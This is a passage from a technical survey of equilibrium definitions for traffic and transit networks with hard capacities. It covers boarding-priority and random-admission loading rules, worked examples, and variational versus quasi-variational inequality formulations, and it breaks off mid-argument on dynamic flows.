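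Under the same assumptions, Smith's definition gives the same equilibria. If a large group can gain by switching to route $q$, any part of it also fits, and route $q$ is no slower for that part than for the whole group. The coordination that Graf and Harks object to therefore doesn't change the equilibria when costs are separable.

With interacting costs, even the two definitions based on small groups can differ. Suppose the main road takes $2 + x_m$ hours instead of $1.5 + x_m$. With everybody on it, both roads take 3 hours. If a group of size $\varepsilon$ moves to the side road, its trip takes $3 - \varepsilon$ hours, so every group gains by moving, however small it is, and the flow is not a capacitated user equilibrium. But as the group shrinks, its travel time approaches the original 3 hours, so the flow is a Bernstein-Smith equilibrium.

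With separable costs, every capacitated user equilibrium also satisfies the spare-capacity definition, because an unsaturated route has no full edge. The converse fails in the fork example, where the 1-hour road is the only edge of the faster route that the slower route does not share. That road has room, so drivers on the 2-hour road can switch to it.

### One traveller or a small group

In the two-road example, no flow is an equilibrium if single travellers can switch. Su and colleagues also let single travellers switch, which is standard for Nash equilibria of nonatomic games, and give a similar example in which people value the trip differently.

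One unit of people can either stay at home or use a single link whose cost equals its load. Their valuations of the trip, in the same units as the cost, are spread evenly between 2 and 3. Without a binding capacity, everybody travels, since the cost is then 1 and everyone values the trip at 2 or more. If the capacity is $1/2$, no flow is an equilibrium, as on the two roads, because even when exactly half travel, someone at home would gain by joining them.

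The usual existence theorem, which David Schmeidler proved in 1973, requires each player's utility to depend continuously on what the population does. Hard capacities violate this assumption, and Su and colleagues note that letting players randomise does not directly repair the argument.

If only groups of positive mass may switch, every flow with exactly half the people on the link is an equilibrium, since no group from home fits. Su and colleagues conclude that the non-existence comes from the choice of equilibrium concept and not from the capacity alone. Allowing only groups to switch does not determine which half travels, however. Total welfare is 1.125 if it is the half with the highest valuations and 0.875 if it is the half with the lowest. A congestion toll of $1/2$ and a capacity fee of $3/2$ bring the total cost of the trip to 2.5, so that exactly those who value it above 2.5 travel.

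For games with fixed demand and one destination per commodity, Su and colleagues also compare three kinds of equilibrium. Every feasible flow that passes the test with single travellers is a Wardrop equilibrium, and therefore a variational equilibrium. Every variational equilibrium is a capacitated user equilibrium, as Correa and colleagues had proved. If a small group could gain by switching from $p$ to $q$, then $q$ would cost less than $p$ at the current costs. Moving the group would then be a feasible change that lowers total cost at those costs, which a variational equilibrium rules out.

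Neither statement holds in reverse. The even split in the two-road example is a counterexample to the converse of the first, and Su and colleagues give another of the same kind. The bridge full of drivers from B is a counterexample to the converse of the second. In that example, the two towns compete for a limited resource, but the gap between the two definitions can also arise when all travellers are alike.

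### An equilibrium that no charges support

Let 1.5 units of travellers go from $s$ to $t$. The edges from $s$ to $u$ and from $w$ to $t$ take no time and each have capacity 1. The edges from $u$ to $t$, from $s$ to $w$ and from $u$ to $w$ each take 1 hour and have no capacity limit. There is also an outside option that takes 10 hours.

| Route | Time in hours | Flow F | Flow G |
|---|---|---|---|
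| $s$–$u$–$t$ | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| $s$–$w$–$t$ | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| $s$–$u$–$w$–$t$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside option | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

In flow G, everybody travels for 1 hour, no edge is full and no route is faster, so G is a capacitated user equilibrium. It is even a Wardrop equilibrium of the network without capacities.

In flow F, the edges $s$–$u$ and $w$–$t$ each carry one unit and are full. Travellers on the outside option would save 9 hours on any other route, but every other route uses at least one of these edges. The outside option uses neither, so leaving it frees no capacity on them, and no positive amount of flow can switch. Travellers on $s$–$u$–$w$–$t$ can switch to either of the shorter routes, but their trip would still take 1 hour. Flow F is therefore also a capacitated user equilibrium.

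Could charges support it? Only the two full edges may carry one. Call the charges $\lambda_{su}$ and $\lambda_{wt}$, measured in hours. Since some travellers use the outside option, no other route may cost less than 10:

$$1 + \lambda_{su} \ge 10, \qquad 1 + \lambda_{wt} \ge 10 .$$

Each charge is therefore at least 9. The route $s$–$u$–$w$–$t$ incurs both, so its total is at least $1 + 9 + 9 = 19$ hours. But one unit of travellers uses this route, and they would prefer the outside option at 10 hours. No nonnegative multipliers satisfy all these conditions, so F is not a variational equilibrium.

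The variational inequality leads to the same conclusion. Since the travel times are constant, we can compare totals over all travellers, which are $1 + 5 = 6$ hours for F and 1.5 hours for G. Moving from F to G is feasible and lowers total travel time. F is wasteful because each traveller on $s$–$u$–$w$–$t$ takes up a place on both full edges when one would do. A charge would make them pay for both places, whereas the capacitated definition depends only on whether they could travel faster.

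One objection is that F is stable only because the travellers cannot coordinate. If half a unit moved from $s$–$u$–$w$–$t$ to $s$–$u$–$t$, it would free half a unit of capacity on $w$–$t$. Travellers on the outside option could then take $s$–$w$–$t$ and save 9 hours each, and nobody would be worse off. But the travellers on $s$–$u$–$w$–$t$ would have to move first, and they would gain nothing by it. A forecast in which a third of the travellers spend 10 hours on a trip that could take 1 hour looks odd.

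The reply is that real travellers cannot coordinate either. Drivers generally do not know whose route choice is keeping them off a road, and cannot arrange an exchange with those drivers. Graf and Harks reject Smith's definition because it lets a group on one route move to another together. Leaving F takes more coordination than that, since two groups on different routes have to move, and one of them has no reason to.

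This seems a good defence of the definition, but F is fragile. Travellers on $s$–$u$–$w$–$t$ are indifferent between three routes, so some may change to $s$–$u$–$t$ by chance. Travellers from the outside option would then fill the space they leave on $w$–$t$, and the change would be hard to reverse. A small charge on $w$–$t$ would have the same effect.

The fragility disappears if the long route is strictly faster. Correa and colleagues have a network of the same shape with one unit of demand, in which the two edges with capacities can each hold half a unit and take a time, in hours, equal to their load. When half the travellers are on the long route, which uses both of these edges, it takes them 1 hour. Each of the shorter routes takes 1.5 hours, so these travellers have a reason to stay. The other half use an outside option that takes $M$ hours. The same calculation as before shows that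 no charges support this equilibrium if $M$ is greater than 2. An authority could still break up the equilibrium with a toll on one of the full edges, but only if the toll were worth more than half an hour.

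## Capacities as loading rules: boarding priority and chance

Under the definitions so far, whether a switch fits does not depend on where a traveller gets on, but on a bus line this matters a great deal. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Priority in Schedule-based User Equilibrium Transit Assignment*, describe evening buses from Hong Kong Island to Kowloon that fill up at the early stops, so that people further along the line have to let several pass. Someone at the first stop can board even if people at later stops will want her place, because they cannot make her get off. A model of such a line therefore needs both a capacity and a loading rule, which determines who gets the available places.

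### Boarding ahead of others

A loading rule needs a network that keeps track of time. Harks, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *Computing User Equilibria for Schedule-Based Transit Networks with Hard Vehicle Capacities*, construct one from a fixed timetable. Each station has a platform node for every time at which a vehicle arrives or leaves, and each vehicle has its own arrival and departure nodes. Five kinds of edges connect them:

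- Waiting edges lead from a platform node to the next one at the same station.
- Boarding edges lead from the platform into a vehicle that is about to leave.
- Driving edges run from a departure to the arrival at the next stop.
- Dwelling edges keep passengers on board while the vehicle stands at a stop.
- Alighting edges lead from the vehicle back to the platform.

Only driving edges have capacities, and travel times are constant, since a full train takes as long as an empty one. Passengers in a commodity share an origin, a destination and a start time. Because some people travel only if the trip is short enough, Harks and colleagues also group passengers by the longest trip they would accept and give each commodity a matching outside option.

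For a boarding edge $b$, let $b^+$ be the driving edge that follows it. Take a feasible flow $x$ and two routes $p, q \in P_i$ with $x_{i,p} > 0$. Route $q$ is an available alternative to $p$ if, for some $\varepsilon \in (0, x_{i,p}]$,

$$x_{b^+}(\varepsilon, p, q) \le c_{b^+} \quad \text{for every boarding edge } b \in q,$$

where the left-hand side is the load of $b^+$ after $\varepsilon$ units have moved from $p$ to $q$. A boarding-priority equilibrium is a feasible flow in which

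$$x_{i,p} > 0 \text{ and } q \text{ is an available alternative to } p \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_p \le \ell_q .$$

The condition applies only to the segment directly after each boarding. A switch may overfill the vehicle two stops later, because the passengers left without room are those who have yet to board.

For example, train A runs from X through Y to Z and has room for one unit of passengers. One unit wants to go from X to Z and another from Y to Z. Everybody can use other services with plenty of room, which take an hour longer for passengers from X and two hours longer for those from Y.

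If some of the passengers from X are not on train A, it has room when it leaves X, so they can board it there and save an hour. In equilibrium, therefore, all of them are on it. The train is full when it reaches Y, and nobody can board there.

| | Train A carries the X group | Train A carries the Y group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours lost by the X group | 0 | 1 |
| Hours lost by the Y group | 2 | 0 |
| Variational equilibrium | no | yes |
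| Capacitated user equilibrium | yes | yes |
| Boarding-priority equilibrium | yes | no |

The variational equilibrium gives the train to the passengers from Y, since this halves the time lost. A charge worth between 1 and 2 hours on the stretch from Y to Z would produce this outcome, and a railway could impose one by selling reserved seats. Without a charge or reservations, a few passengers at X would board anyway, and equally many at Y would find no room. The capacitated definition excludes this switch because, on paper, it would push the load between Y and Z above the capacity. But the capacity does not stop the passengers from X, who are already on the train when it reaches Y.

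In these networks, every boarding-priority equilibrium is also a capacitated user equilibrium. A switch that keeps all loads within capacity leaves room at each boarding, so the priority rule allows it too. The rule also allows other switches, so fewer flows are equilibria under it. In the example, the variational equilibrium is not a boarding-priority equilibrium.

Harks and colleagues also express priority as a cost, which is zero on a boarding edge $b$ while the load on $b^+$ is within capacity and prohibitive above that. Passengers already on board count towards the load but do not use the boarding edge, so they never incur its cost. With these costs, the boarding-priority equilibria are exactly the Bernstein-Smith equilibria, and Harks and colleagues prove that at least one exists.

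### First come, first served

This rule puts people on board ahead of people on the platform, but it does not rank those who board at the same stop. Nguyen, Pallottino and Malucelli (2001), in *A Modeling Framework for Passenger Assignment on a Transport Network with Timetables*, had already included such a ranking. In their network, several edges lead into each departure of a vehicle. Edge 0 carries the passengers who stay on board. Edges $1, \dots, n$ carry those who board or transfer, in the order in which they reached the stop. If the vehicle has capacity $c$ and edge $k$ carries $x_k$ passengers, the available capacity of edge $m$ is

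$$q_m(x) = c - \sum_{k=0}^{m} x_k .$$

Only passengers with the same or higher priority reduce the capacity available to a passenger. A vehicle can therefore leave full and still have available capacity for someone who comes early enough. The available capacity $Q_p(x)$ of a route is the smallest available capacity among its boarding and transfer edges. A feasible flow is an equilibrium if no passenger could do better by switching to a route with $Q_p(x) > 0$.

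Feng and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an example. An express with five places stops at C at 8:00 on its way to D, with two passengers already on board. Two more passengers walked to the platform at 7:54. Another two arrived at 7:55 on a slow train that also goes on to D, and they want to change to the express. The passengers on board keep their places and those who walked board next, which leaves one place. One passenger from the slow train takes it and needs 46 minutes for the whole trip, while the other stays on the slow train and needs 56.

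Suppose that one of those who came on foot takes the slow train instead, which makes her trip 10 minutes longer, and a second passenger from the slow train gets her place on the express, which makes that passenger's trip 10 minutes shorter. The total travel time of the six passengers is 178 minutes in both cases. Since this is the lowest possible total, both flows are variational equilibria. Only the original flow is an equilibrium under first come, first served, because in the new one the passenger who came on foot could still board the express.

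Passengers can also improve their position in the order by leaving home earlier. Nguyen and colleagues include this choice by adding an early-departure penalty to the cost of a route. In their main example, 21 passengers want to reach the same destination between 9:00 and 9:15, and each vehicle holds 20.

| Route | Leaves home | Cost | Flow without priority | Flow with priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
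| Line 1, then transfer to line 2 | 8:45 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Line 2 from one stop earlier | 8:30 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A separate service | 8:15 | 75 | 1 | 1 |

If a full vehicle is closed to everyone, 20 passengers can take the best route and one the worst. But the passenger on the worst route could board line 2 one stop earlier, before the others transfer to it, and one of them would have to stay behind. Under priority, the earlier stop must therefore have no available capacity, so 20 passengers board there. They leave home a quarter of an hour earlier to catch the vehicle they would have caught anyway. The one passenger beyond capacity thus raises the total cost from 675 to 1,275.

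Passengers can also travel in the wrong direction to secure a place. Nguyen and colleagues describe a passenger going from a to d who should change at b to a busy line. She may instead ride past b to c, where that line starts, and board there, so that she already has a place when she comes back through b.

A difficulty remains in the example with 21 passengers. Once 20 of them board line 2 early, each of these 20 could instead leave home later and transfer to line 2, using the place she had given up. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a "switching passenger" option, which counts that place as available to her, from an "additional passenger" option, which does not.

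With the switching option, the example has no equilibrium. Anyone who boards early would gain by leaving later, but once nobody boards early, the passenger on the worst route would gain by doing so. Nguyen and colleagues therefore adopt the additional-passenger option, under which the flow in the last column is an equilibrium. This option is also fairly realistic here, since the passenger on the separate service would gladly take the freed place one stop before its former holder tried to get on. Harks and colleagues do count the place that a passenger frees, but they avoid this cycle because their passengers have fixed start times, so two routes that end on the same train take equally long.

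In a larger test with four groups of ten passengers, Nguyen and colleagues find that priority also changes who benefits. The assignment with the lowest total cost, 2,050, puts one whole group on a route with a cost of 25 per passenger. Under priority, five members of another group get ahead of them and reduce their own costs by 30 each. Nobody in the first group can then use its lowest-cost route, and half of the group has a cost of 55 per passenger. The total cost rises only slightly, to 2,075.

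### Priority without a common price

Nguyen and colleagues defined their equilibrium by a test on routes but had no exact method to find one. Feng and colleagues restate it as a complementarity problem, a system of conditions on pairs of numbers. The notation $0 \le a \perp b \ge 0$ means that neither number is negative and at least one of them is zero. A flow $x$ is an equilibrium if there are numbers $\mu_i$ and $v_{i,p}$ such that, for every commodity $i$ and route $p \in P_i$,

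$$0 \le x_{i,p} \;\perp\; \ell_p(x) + v_{i,p} - \mu_i \ge 0,$$

$$0 \le v_{i,p} \;\perp\; Q_p(x) \ge 0,$$

$$0 \le \mu_i \;\perp\; \sum_{p \in P_i} x_{i,p} - d_i \ge 0 .$$

One can take $\mu_i$ to be the highest cost that anyone in commodity $i$ incurs. If a used route $p$ has a lower cost, $v_{i,p}$ is the difference. By the second line, $v_{i,p}$ can be positive only if the route has no available capacity, so any route with available capacity must have a cost of at least $\mu_i$.

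The second line also enforces the capacities, because the capacity available to the passengers who board last is the vehicle's capacity minus its whole load, and this must not be negative. The third line makes the flow meet demand. If a commodity's flow exceeded its demand, $\mu_i$ would have to be zero. Since route costs are positive by assumption, the first line would then imply that nobody in the commodity travels, a contradiction.

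These conditions closely resemble those for Beckmann's program with capacities, where the multipliers $\lambda_e$ also equalise costs. But $v_{i,p}$ is specific to a commodity and a route, whereas everyone who uses a full edge faces the same $\lambda_e$. No common charge keeps the X group on train A and the Y group off it, just as none supported the flow in which drivers from town B fill the bridge. The complementarity problem, however, allows $v_{i,p}$ to be 0 for the X group and 2 for the Y group.

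Nobody pays these amounts, so they need another interpretation. Feng and colleagues, in a refined version that also excludes some implausible equilibria, attach them to boarding, dwelling and transfer edges and interpret them as the anxiety of passengers who cannot be sure of getting on. This interpretation seems strained in an equilibrium where everybody's route works out as planned, but the mathematics does not depend on it.

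Feng and colleagues apply the refined model to students travelling from a residence to the main campus of the University of Hong Kong. The bus takes about 30 minutes, holds 122 people and leaves every half hour. The metro takes about 17 minutes, but its passengers then queue for lifts to the campus. Each lift holds 24 people. Because the lifts run at full capacity with fixed stops, the model treats them as scheduled vehicles too.

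Nobody takes the bus when there are 400 students or fewer, and about 93 do when there are 500. With 600 students the bus is full, and its passengers come to the stop 2 minutes earlier than necessary to get a place. With 700 they come 5 minutes earlier, which makes the bus almost as unattractive as the worst metro trip. Competition for priority thus partly replaces a price, as it did for the 21 passengers, but travellers lose time instead of money and the operator receives nothing.

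### Admission by chance

Arrival times do not always determine who boards. Passengers who step off the same train reach the next platform together, and passengers on a crowded platform soon get out of order. In *A Strategic Flow Model of Traffic Assignment in Static Capacitated Networks*, Marcotte, Nguyen and Schoeb (2004) treat admission to a full edge as random and assume that travellers take the risk of not getting on into account.

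In *A Strategic Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Capacitated Networks*, Zimmermann, Frejinger and Marcotte (2018) use loading rules because they think the equilibrium produced by steep cost functions or queueing multipliers makes no behavioural sense. Those methods keep loads within capacity, but travellers choose routes without considering that they might fail to get on.

In the model of Marcotte and co-authors, a traveller chooses a strategy instead of a route. A strategy ranks the outgoing edges at every node, and the traveller takes the highest-ranked edge that still has room when her turn comes. She knows her strategy in advance but not her route. The idea comes from earlier transit models in which passengers wait for whichever of several lines arrives first.

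Zimmermann and colleagues show how to calculate the chances of admission at a node with 30 travellers. Edge 1 has room for 8 and edge 2 for 10, while edge 3 has no limit. Ten travellers rank edge 1 first, then edge 2, then edge 3. The other 20 rank edge 2 first, then edge 1, then edge 3. All 30 travellers stand in a single queue in random order.

1. Edge 2 fills up first. By the time half the queue has passed, 10 of the 20 travellers who want it have taken all its places, and 5 travellers have taken edge 1.
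2. The remaining 15 now all want edge 1, which has 3 places left. One in five of them gets on.
3. The last 12 take edge 3.

A traveller who ranks edge 2 first therefore gets it with probability $1/2$, edge 1 with probability $1/2 \times 1/5 = 1/10$, and edge 3 with probability $4/10$. One who ranks edge 1 first gets it with probability $6/10$. These probabilities depend on the queueing rule as well as the capacities. Marcotte and co-authors also consider separate queues for the edges.

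Let $z$ be the list of how many travellers use each strategy, and let $\pi_{s,p}(z)$ be the probability that strategy $s$ leads to route $p$. The expected cost of $s$ is

$$C_s(z) = \sum_p \pi_{s,p}(z)\, \ell_p ,$$

and in equilibrium every traveller uses a strategy with the lowest expected cost for her trip. Equivalently, $z^*$ solves the variational inequality

$$\sum_s C_s(z^*)\,(z_s - z^*_s) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z \text{ that serve the demand.}$$

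The set of permitted $z$ does not depend on the capacities. Any number of travellers may try to use a full edge, and some are turned away under the loading rule, so there is no need to determine which switches the capacities allow. But the cost function is complicated. Evaluating it requires a loading calculation for the whole network, and it is not the gradient of any function, so there is no counterpart to Beckmann's program.

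The risk of failure can change the outcome considerably. At stop C, the slow train leaves at 7:55 and the express comes at 8:00, so a passenger who wants to change must get off before she knows whether she will get a place. If she fails, she has to take the next express and arrives late, at a total cost of 76. Suppose that $y$ of the two units of passengers on the slow train get off and compete at random for the one remaining unit of places, with $y \ge 1$. Their expected cost is

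$$\frac{1}{y} \cdot 46 + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{y}\Bigr) \cdot 76 = 76 - \frac{30}{y} .$$

This equals the 56 minutes of the slow train when $y = 1.5$. In equilibrium, one and a half units get off and half a unit is left behind. Everyone expects a cost of 56, so on average nobody gains from the places on the express. The queue at the full road cancelled the advantage of the fast road in the same way. In the model with available capacity, exactly one unit gets off and all of it boards the express, so the total cost for the two units is 102 instead of 112.

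Strategies are awkward to list, because their number grows exponentially with the network. Zimmermann and colleagues replace them with a choice at each node, building on a model for networks without capacities that Baillon and Cominetti published in 2008. When a traveller reaches the end of edge $k$, she sees the set $S$ of next edges that have room. Her lowest expected remaining cost is

$$V(k, S) = \min_{a \in S} \bigl\{ \ell_a + \mathbb{E}\,[\,V(a, S_a)\,] \bigr\},$$

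where $S_a$ is the random set of edges that she will find open at the end of $a$. In equilibrium, the choices of all travellers produce the same probabilities for $S_a$ that each of them expects.

The model can also include a second source of chance, errors in how travellers perceive the costs. Travellers then spread over all open edges, with more choosing the lower-cost ones. Without such errors, the flows on a small test network match those of Marcotte and co-authors. The version published in 2021 only handles networks without cycles. Timetable networks have no cycles because time only moves forward, but most road networks do.

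### Priority and chance together

On real platforms, boarding order is partly fixed and partly random. Hamdouch, Marcotte and Nguyen (2004), in *Capacitated transit assignment with loading priorities*, apply strategies to transit lines with such a boarding order. At each stop, a passenger ranks the lines and boards the first vehicle on her list that has room. Her position in the queue and her delay vary from day to day. Hamdouch et al. prove that an equilibrium exists.

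*Schedule-based transit assignment model with travel strategies and capacity constraints* extends this approach to a timetable network in which passengers also choose when to leave home. A passenger's ranking at a stop may depend on the time and how long she has waited, so she can become less choosy after a bus has left without her. If there are few services, a strategy reduces to an ordinary route. The expected cost includes fares, waiting, and penalties for leaving too early or arriving too late.

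Priority makes these expected costs jump. Suppose a bus has one unit of places and arrives with $y$ units of passengers on board, and $w$ units are waiting to get on in random order. Each of them succeeds with probability

$$\min\Bigl\{1, \frac{1-y}{w}\Bigr\} .$$

As $y$ approaches 1 and $w$ approaches 0, this fraction can tend to any value from 0 to 1, depending on which of the two changes faster. No value assigned at the limit makes the probability continuous, so the usual existence proofs, which need continuous costs, do not apply. The expected costs are still lower semicontinuous, the property Bernstein and Smith used for tolls that rise in steps. This is enough to prove that the variational inequality over strategies has a solution, even if the costs are not monotone.

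### Average costs and individual passengers

Feng and colleagues object to models that represent a group by its expected cost. They mainly criticize a common kind of simulation that groups passengers by route and departure time, loads them onto vehicles according to the priority rules, and gives each group its average cost. In equilibrium no group can lower its average, but members of the same group may have very different trips. Passengers who get off the slow train at stop C all have an expected cost of 56, but some arrive after 46 minutes while the others have a cost of 76 and would have done better to stay on the slow train.

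Feng and colleagues point out that, in a model with a continuum of travellers, such differences persist however small the groups become, because vehicles run at separate times. If half of a group gets on the 8:00 express and the rest must wait for the next one, their departures are 20 minutes apart. The framework with available capacity avoids averages by comparing each passenger's actual cost with the costs of the routes still open to her.

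The reply depends on what is being averaged. If a passenger's place in the queue changes every day, as Hamdouch and colleagues assume, then over a few months each member of the group has about the same mixture of good and bad trips, and the expected cost reflects her own long-run experience. In a strategy model, a passenger who fails to board can also take the next option in her ranking. *Cost Functions for Strategies in Schedule-Based Transit Networks with Limited Vehicle Capacities* (2012) likewise assumes that passengers know the timetable and realise they may be unable to board. Some passengers may dislike the risk itself, and Harks and colleagues list risk aversion among the later additions to these models.

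This reply works well for a crowd that mixes afresh each morning. It is weaker if commuters stand at the same spot on the platform every day, because the same people would then board and the others would be left behind each time. No commuter would experience the average, and those left behind would have good reason to change their plans.

But the alternative is also incomplete. The two passengers who arrive at stop C on the slow train have equal priority, so first come, first served does not determine which of them gets the last place. In the equilibrium of Feng and colleagues, one gets off and the other stays on, as if both knew the result in advance. That is plausible if habit or a booking determines who gets the place. Otherwise the passenger who gets off takes a risk, and the strategy models describe her situation better.

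How much the loading rule matters depends on what a planner wants to know. Binder, Maknoon and Bierlaire (2017), in *Exogenous priority rules for the capacitated passenger assignment problem*, loaded passengers in different orders and found that the order had little effect on the average delay or on the number left without a place, but a substantial effect on individual passengers. Averages may therefore be fairly reliable even if the loading rule is wrong, at least when the order is set outside the model. The 21 passengers, by contrast, could change the order by leaving home earlier, and their competition for a better position in it almost doubled the total cost.

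## Variational or quasi-variational inequality

The variational inequality uses one fixed set of flows, as if travellers could make the same changes whatever the others do. With hard capacities, however, the routes a traveller can switch to depend on how full the network already is. A quasi-variational inequality instead lets the set depend on the flow.

### A set that moves with the flow

Harks and colleagues define $M(x)$ as the set of flows that can be reached from a flow $x$ by a single permitted switch. A switch moves $\varepsilon$ units of a commodity $i$ from a route $p$ to a route $q$, where $0 < \varepsilon \le x_{i,p}$, and produces the flow $x(\varepsilon, p, q)$. For a capacitated user equilibrium, a switch is permitted if $x(\varepsilon, p, q)$ lies in $Z$, the set of feasible flows, and for a boarding-priority equilibrium, if the switching passengers find room wherever they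 board.

A feasible flow $x^*$ solves the quasi-variational inequality, or QVI, if

$$\sum_i \sum_{p \in P_i} \ell_p(x^*)\,\bigl(y_{i,p} - x^*_{i,p}\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } y \in M(x^*).$$

The quasi-variational inequality differs from the variational inequality (VI) only in that $M(x^*)$ replaces $Z$. But $M(x^*)$ depends on the unknown $x^*$, so we can't write down the set before solving the problem.

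In the two-road example, suppose 0.6 units use the fast road, which then takes 1.6 hours. It has room for another 0.4 units, so $M(x)$ includes switches of up to that size from the slow road. Each unit that switches saves 2.4 hours, so the inequality fails. Once the fast road is full, $M(x)$ contains only switches from the fast road to the slow one, which add 2 hours per unit, so the inequality holds.

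For the constant travel times of their timetable networks, Harks and colleagues prove that a feasible flow is an equilibrium exactly when it solves the QVI. Take any $y = x^*(\varepsilon, p, q)$ in $M(x^*)$. It differs from $x^*$ only in having $\varepsilon$ units less on $p$ and $\varepsilon$ units more on $q$, so the sum reduces to

$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(\ell_q(x^*) - \ell_p(x^*)\bigr).$$

This is nonnegative exactly when $\ell_p(x^*) \le \ell_q(x^*)$. The QVI therefore holds if and only if no permitted switch leads to a faster route, which is the definition of equilibrium.

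The same calculation works for travel times that depend continuously on load. The QVI compares costs at the current flow, so under the capacity rule its solutions are the Bernstein-Smith equilibria. However, when costs interact, these need not be capacitated user equilibria, as shown by the earlier example in which the main road and the side road both take 3 hours.

The QVI adds little to the definition, since the proof takes three lines. It is mainly useful for putting both kinds of equilibrium in the same form, so one can compare them by comparing two sets.

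### Which solutions the inequalities share

Under the capacity rule, every permitted switch leads to another feasible flow, so $M(x)$ is a subset of $Z$. A flow that satisfies the inequality for all of $Z$ also satisfies it for $M(x)$, so every VI solution solves the QVI.

The converse fails for flow F in the four-route network. One can break the change from F to flow G, in which everybody takes a short route, into three switches:

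- 0.75 units move from the long route to $s$–$u$–$t$, at no gain or loss.
- 0.25 units move from the long route to $s$–$w$–$t$, also at no gain or loss.
- 0.5 units move from the outside option to $s$–$w$–$t$ and save 9 hours per unit.

In the VI, the three switches are taken together and the sum is $-4.5$, so F is not a solution. In the QVI, each switch is taken alone. The first two change nothing, and the third is not in $M(x)$ because the edge $w$–$t$ is full until the others have moved, so F solves the QVI.

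In general, any change from one flow to another that serves the same demand consists of switches from routes that lose traffic to routes that gain it. If each of these switches is possible alone, the QVI implies the VI. This condition holds for two separate roads but not for the bridge shared by towns A and B, where a driver from B has to leave before one from A can cross. Adding all weighted averages of the flows in $M(x)$ would not make the QVI imply the VI either, because the inequality is linear in $y$, so if it holds for two flows it also holds for every weighted average of them.

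Under boarding priority, even the first inclusion fails. The flow in which passengers from Y fill train A solves the VI. It does not solve the QVI, because a small group at X can still board, and the resulting flow belongs to $M(x)$ although it lies outside $Z$.

The QVI holds and the VI fails when the passengers from X are on the train. Each inequality has exactly one solution in this example, so the two solutions differ. A planner who solved the VI for this line would forecast the wrong passengers on the train.

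If switches can leave $Z$, standard existence theorems for QVIs also do not apply, because they assume that every permitted move stays within $Z$.

### When the set moves because demand does

Transport theorists used QVIs long before this, but mostly to model elastic demand, meaning that fewer people travel when trips take longer. An early example is *Quasi-Variational Inequalities* (De Luca and Maugeri, 1989).

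In a simple version, the demand of commodity $i$ is a function $D_i(x)$ of the current flow. Let $K(x)$ be the set of flows that respect all capacities and serve this demand:

$$K(x) = \Bigl\{\, y \ge 0 \;:\; y_e \le c_e \text{ for all } e, \;\; \sum_{p \in P_i} y_{i,p} = D_i(x) \text{ for all } i \,\Bigr\}.$$

An equilibrium is a flow $x^* \in K(x^*)$ that satisfies the usual inequality for all $y \in K(x^*)$. The condition $x^* \in K(x^*)$ means that the flow serves exactly the demand it generates.

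*Quasi-variational inequalities in transportation networks* (Scrimali, 2004) combines elastic demand with capacities, delays and data that change over time, and proves that solutions exist. Barbagallo (2012) adds weights to represent congestion and proves a continuity result for the equilibria.

The set $K(x)$ depends on $x$ only through demand. If demand is constant, $K(x)$ equals $Z$ for every $x$, and the QVI becomes the ordinary VI. Flow F therefore does not solve this kind of QVI, although it solves the one based on small switches. Two models that both use a QVI can thus treat full roads differently.

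Elastic demand often does not need a moving set. Graf and Harks use a known method to turn it into fixed demand, adding an edge from each commodity's origin to its destination for people who stay at home. When $Q$ people travel, this edge has cost $\Theta_i(Q)$, the longest trip that the last of them would accept. Since $\Theta_i$ never rises with $Q$, the edge's cost never falls as more people stay at home, just as a road's cost never falls with traffic. This works if a commodity's demand depends only on the cost of its own trip. Harks and colleagues get a similar effect with outside options.

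The two treatments can give different results when a capacity binds. Suppose a single road takes $1 + x$ hours and has a capacity of 1, and $5 - \tau$ units of people want to travel if the trip takes $\tau$ hours. A flow that serves its own demand satisfies $x = 5 - (1+x)$, so $x = 2$, which exceeds the capacity, and the QVI with elastic demand has no solution. The VI with the additional edge has a solution in which one unit travels for 2 hours and the road is full, although the next person at home would accept a trip of 4 hours. The demand function gives the same flow only if the multiplier of 2 hours is added to the travel time, as if travellers paid a toll or waited in a queue.

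### Flows over time

In a static network, the VI has a solution whenever a feasible flow exists and costs are continuous. These conditions do not guarantee a solution when traffic moves through the network over time.

A dynamic flow $h$ gives, for every route $p$ and time $t$, the rate $h_p(t)$ at which travellers start out on that route. Let $\Psi_p(h,t)$ be the cost of starting on $p$ at time $t$. It can include a penalty for arriving early or late. If $S$ is the set of dynamic flows that respect the capacities, the natural counterpart of the VI is to find $h^* \in S$ with

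$$\sum_p \int \Psi_p(h^*,t)\,\bigl(h_p(t) - h^*_p(t)\bigr)\,dt \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } h \in S .$$

This VI is infinite-dimensional, because a flow is now a list of functions and not a list of numbers.

Zhong, Sumalee and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic user equilibrium with side constraints for a traffic network*, used this inequality to model limits on the number of vehicles on a road. In their model, travellers choose a route and a departure time. As in the static model, the multipliers act as tolls or waits. If the limit is the number of vehicles that physically fit, the multiplier represents the effort needed to prevent the queue from spilling back onto earlier roads. Zhong and colleagues also claimed that the VI always has a solution under mild conditions. Their proof assumed that $S$ is convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible flows is feasible.

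That is not the case in a network by Graf and Harks, where two roads lead to a third with limited room. In the simple form of this counterexample, traffic reaches a fork at 2 units an hour for 2 hours. An upper and a lower road lead from the fork to the third road, say a tunnel. Each of the two roads takes 2 hours when empty, plus half an hour for every unit of traffic on it. The tunnel always takes 2 hours and may hold at most 2 units.

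Suppose everybody takes the upper road. A driver who enters it at time $t$ finds $2t$ units ahead of her, since nobody leaves the road before time 2. She therefore takes $2 + t$ hours and reaches the tunnel at time $2 + 2t$. The traffic that set out over 2 hours arrives over 4 hours, at a rate of 1 unit an hour. The tunnel fills to exactly 2 units, so the flow is feasible. The flow with everybody on the lower road is also feasible, by symmetry.

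Suppose traffic splits evenly. A driver who starts at time $t$ finds only $t$ units ahead of her and reaches the tunnel at time $2 + 1.5t$. Each road delivers two thirds of a unit an hour, so traffic enters the tunnel at $4/3$ units an hour. The tunnel reaches its limit at time 3.5, half an hour before the first driver comes out, and more traffic keeps arriving. The even split is therefore infeasible, even though it is a mixture of two feasible flows.

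In fact, no other split is feasible either. The argument that Graf and Harks use for their full example is particularly simple here:

1. Nobody leaves the tunnel before time 4, so at most 2 units may reach it by then.
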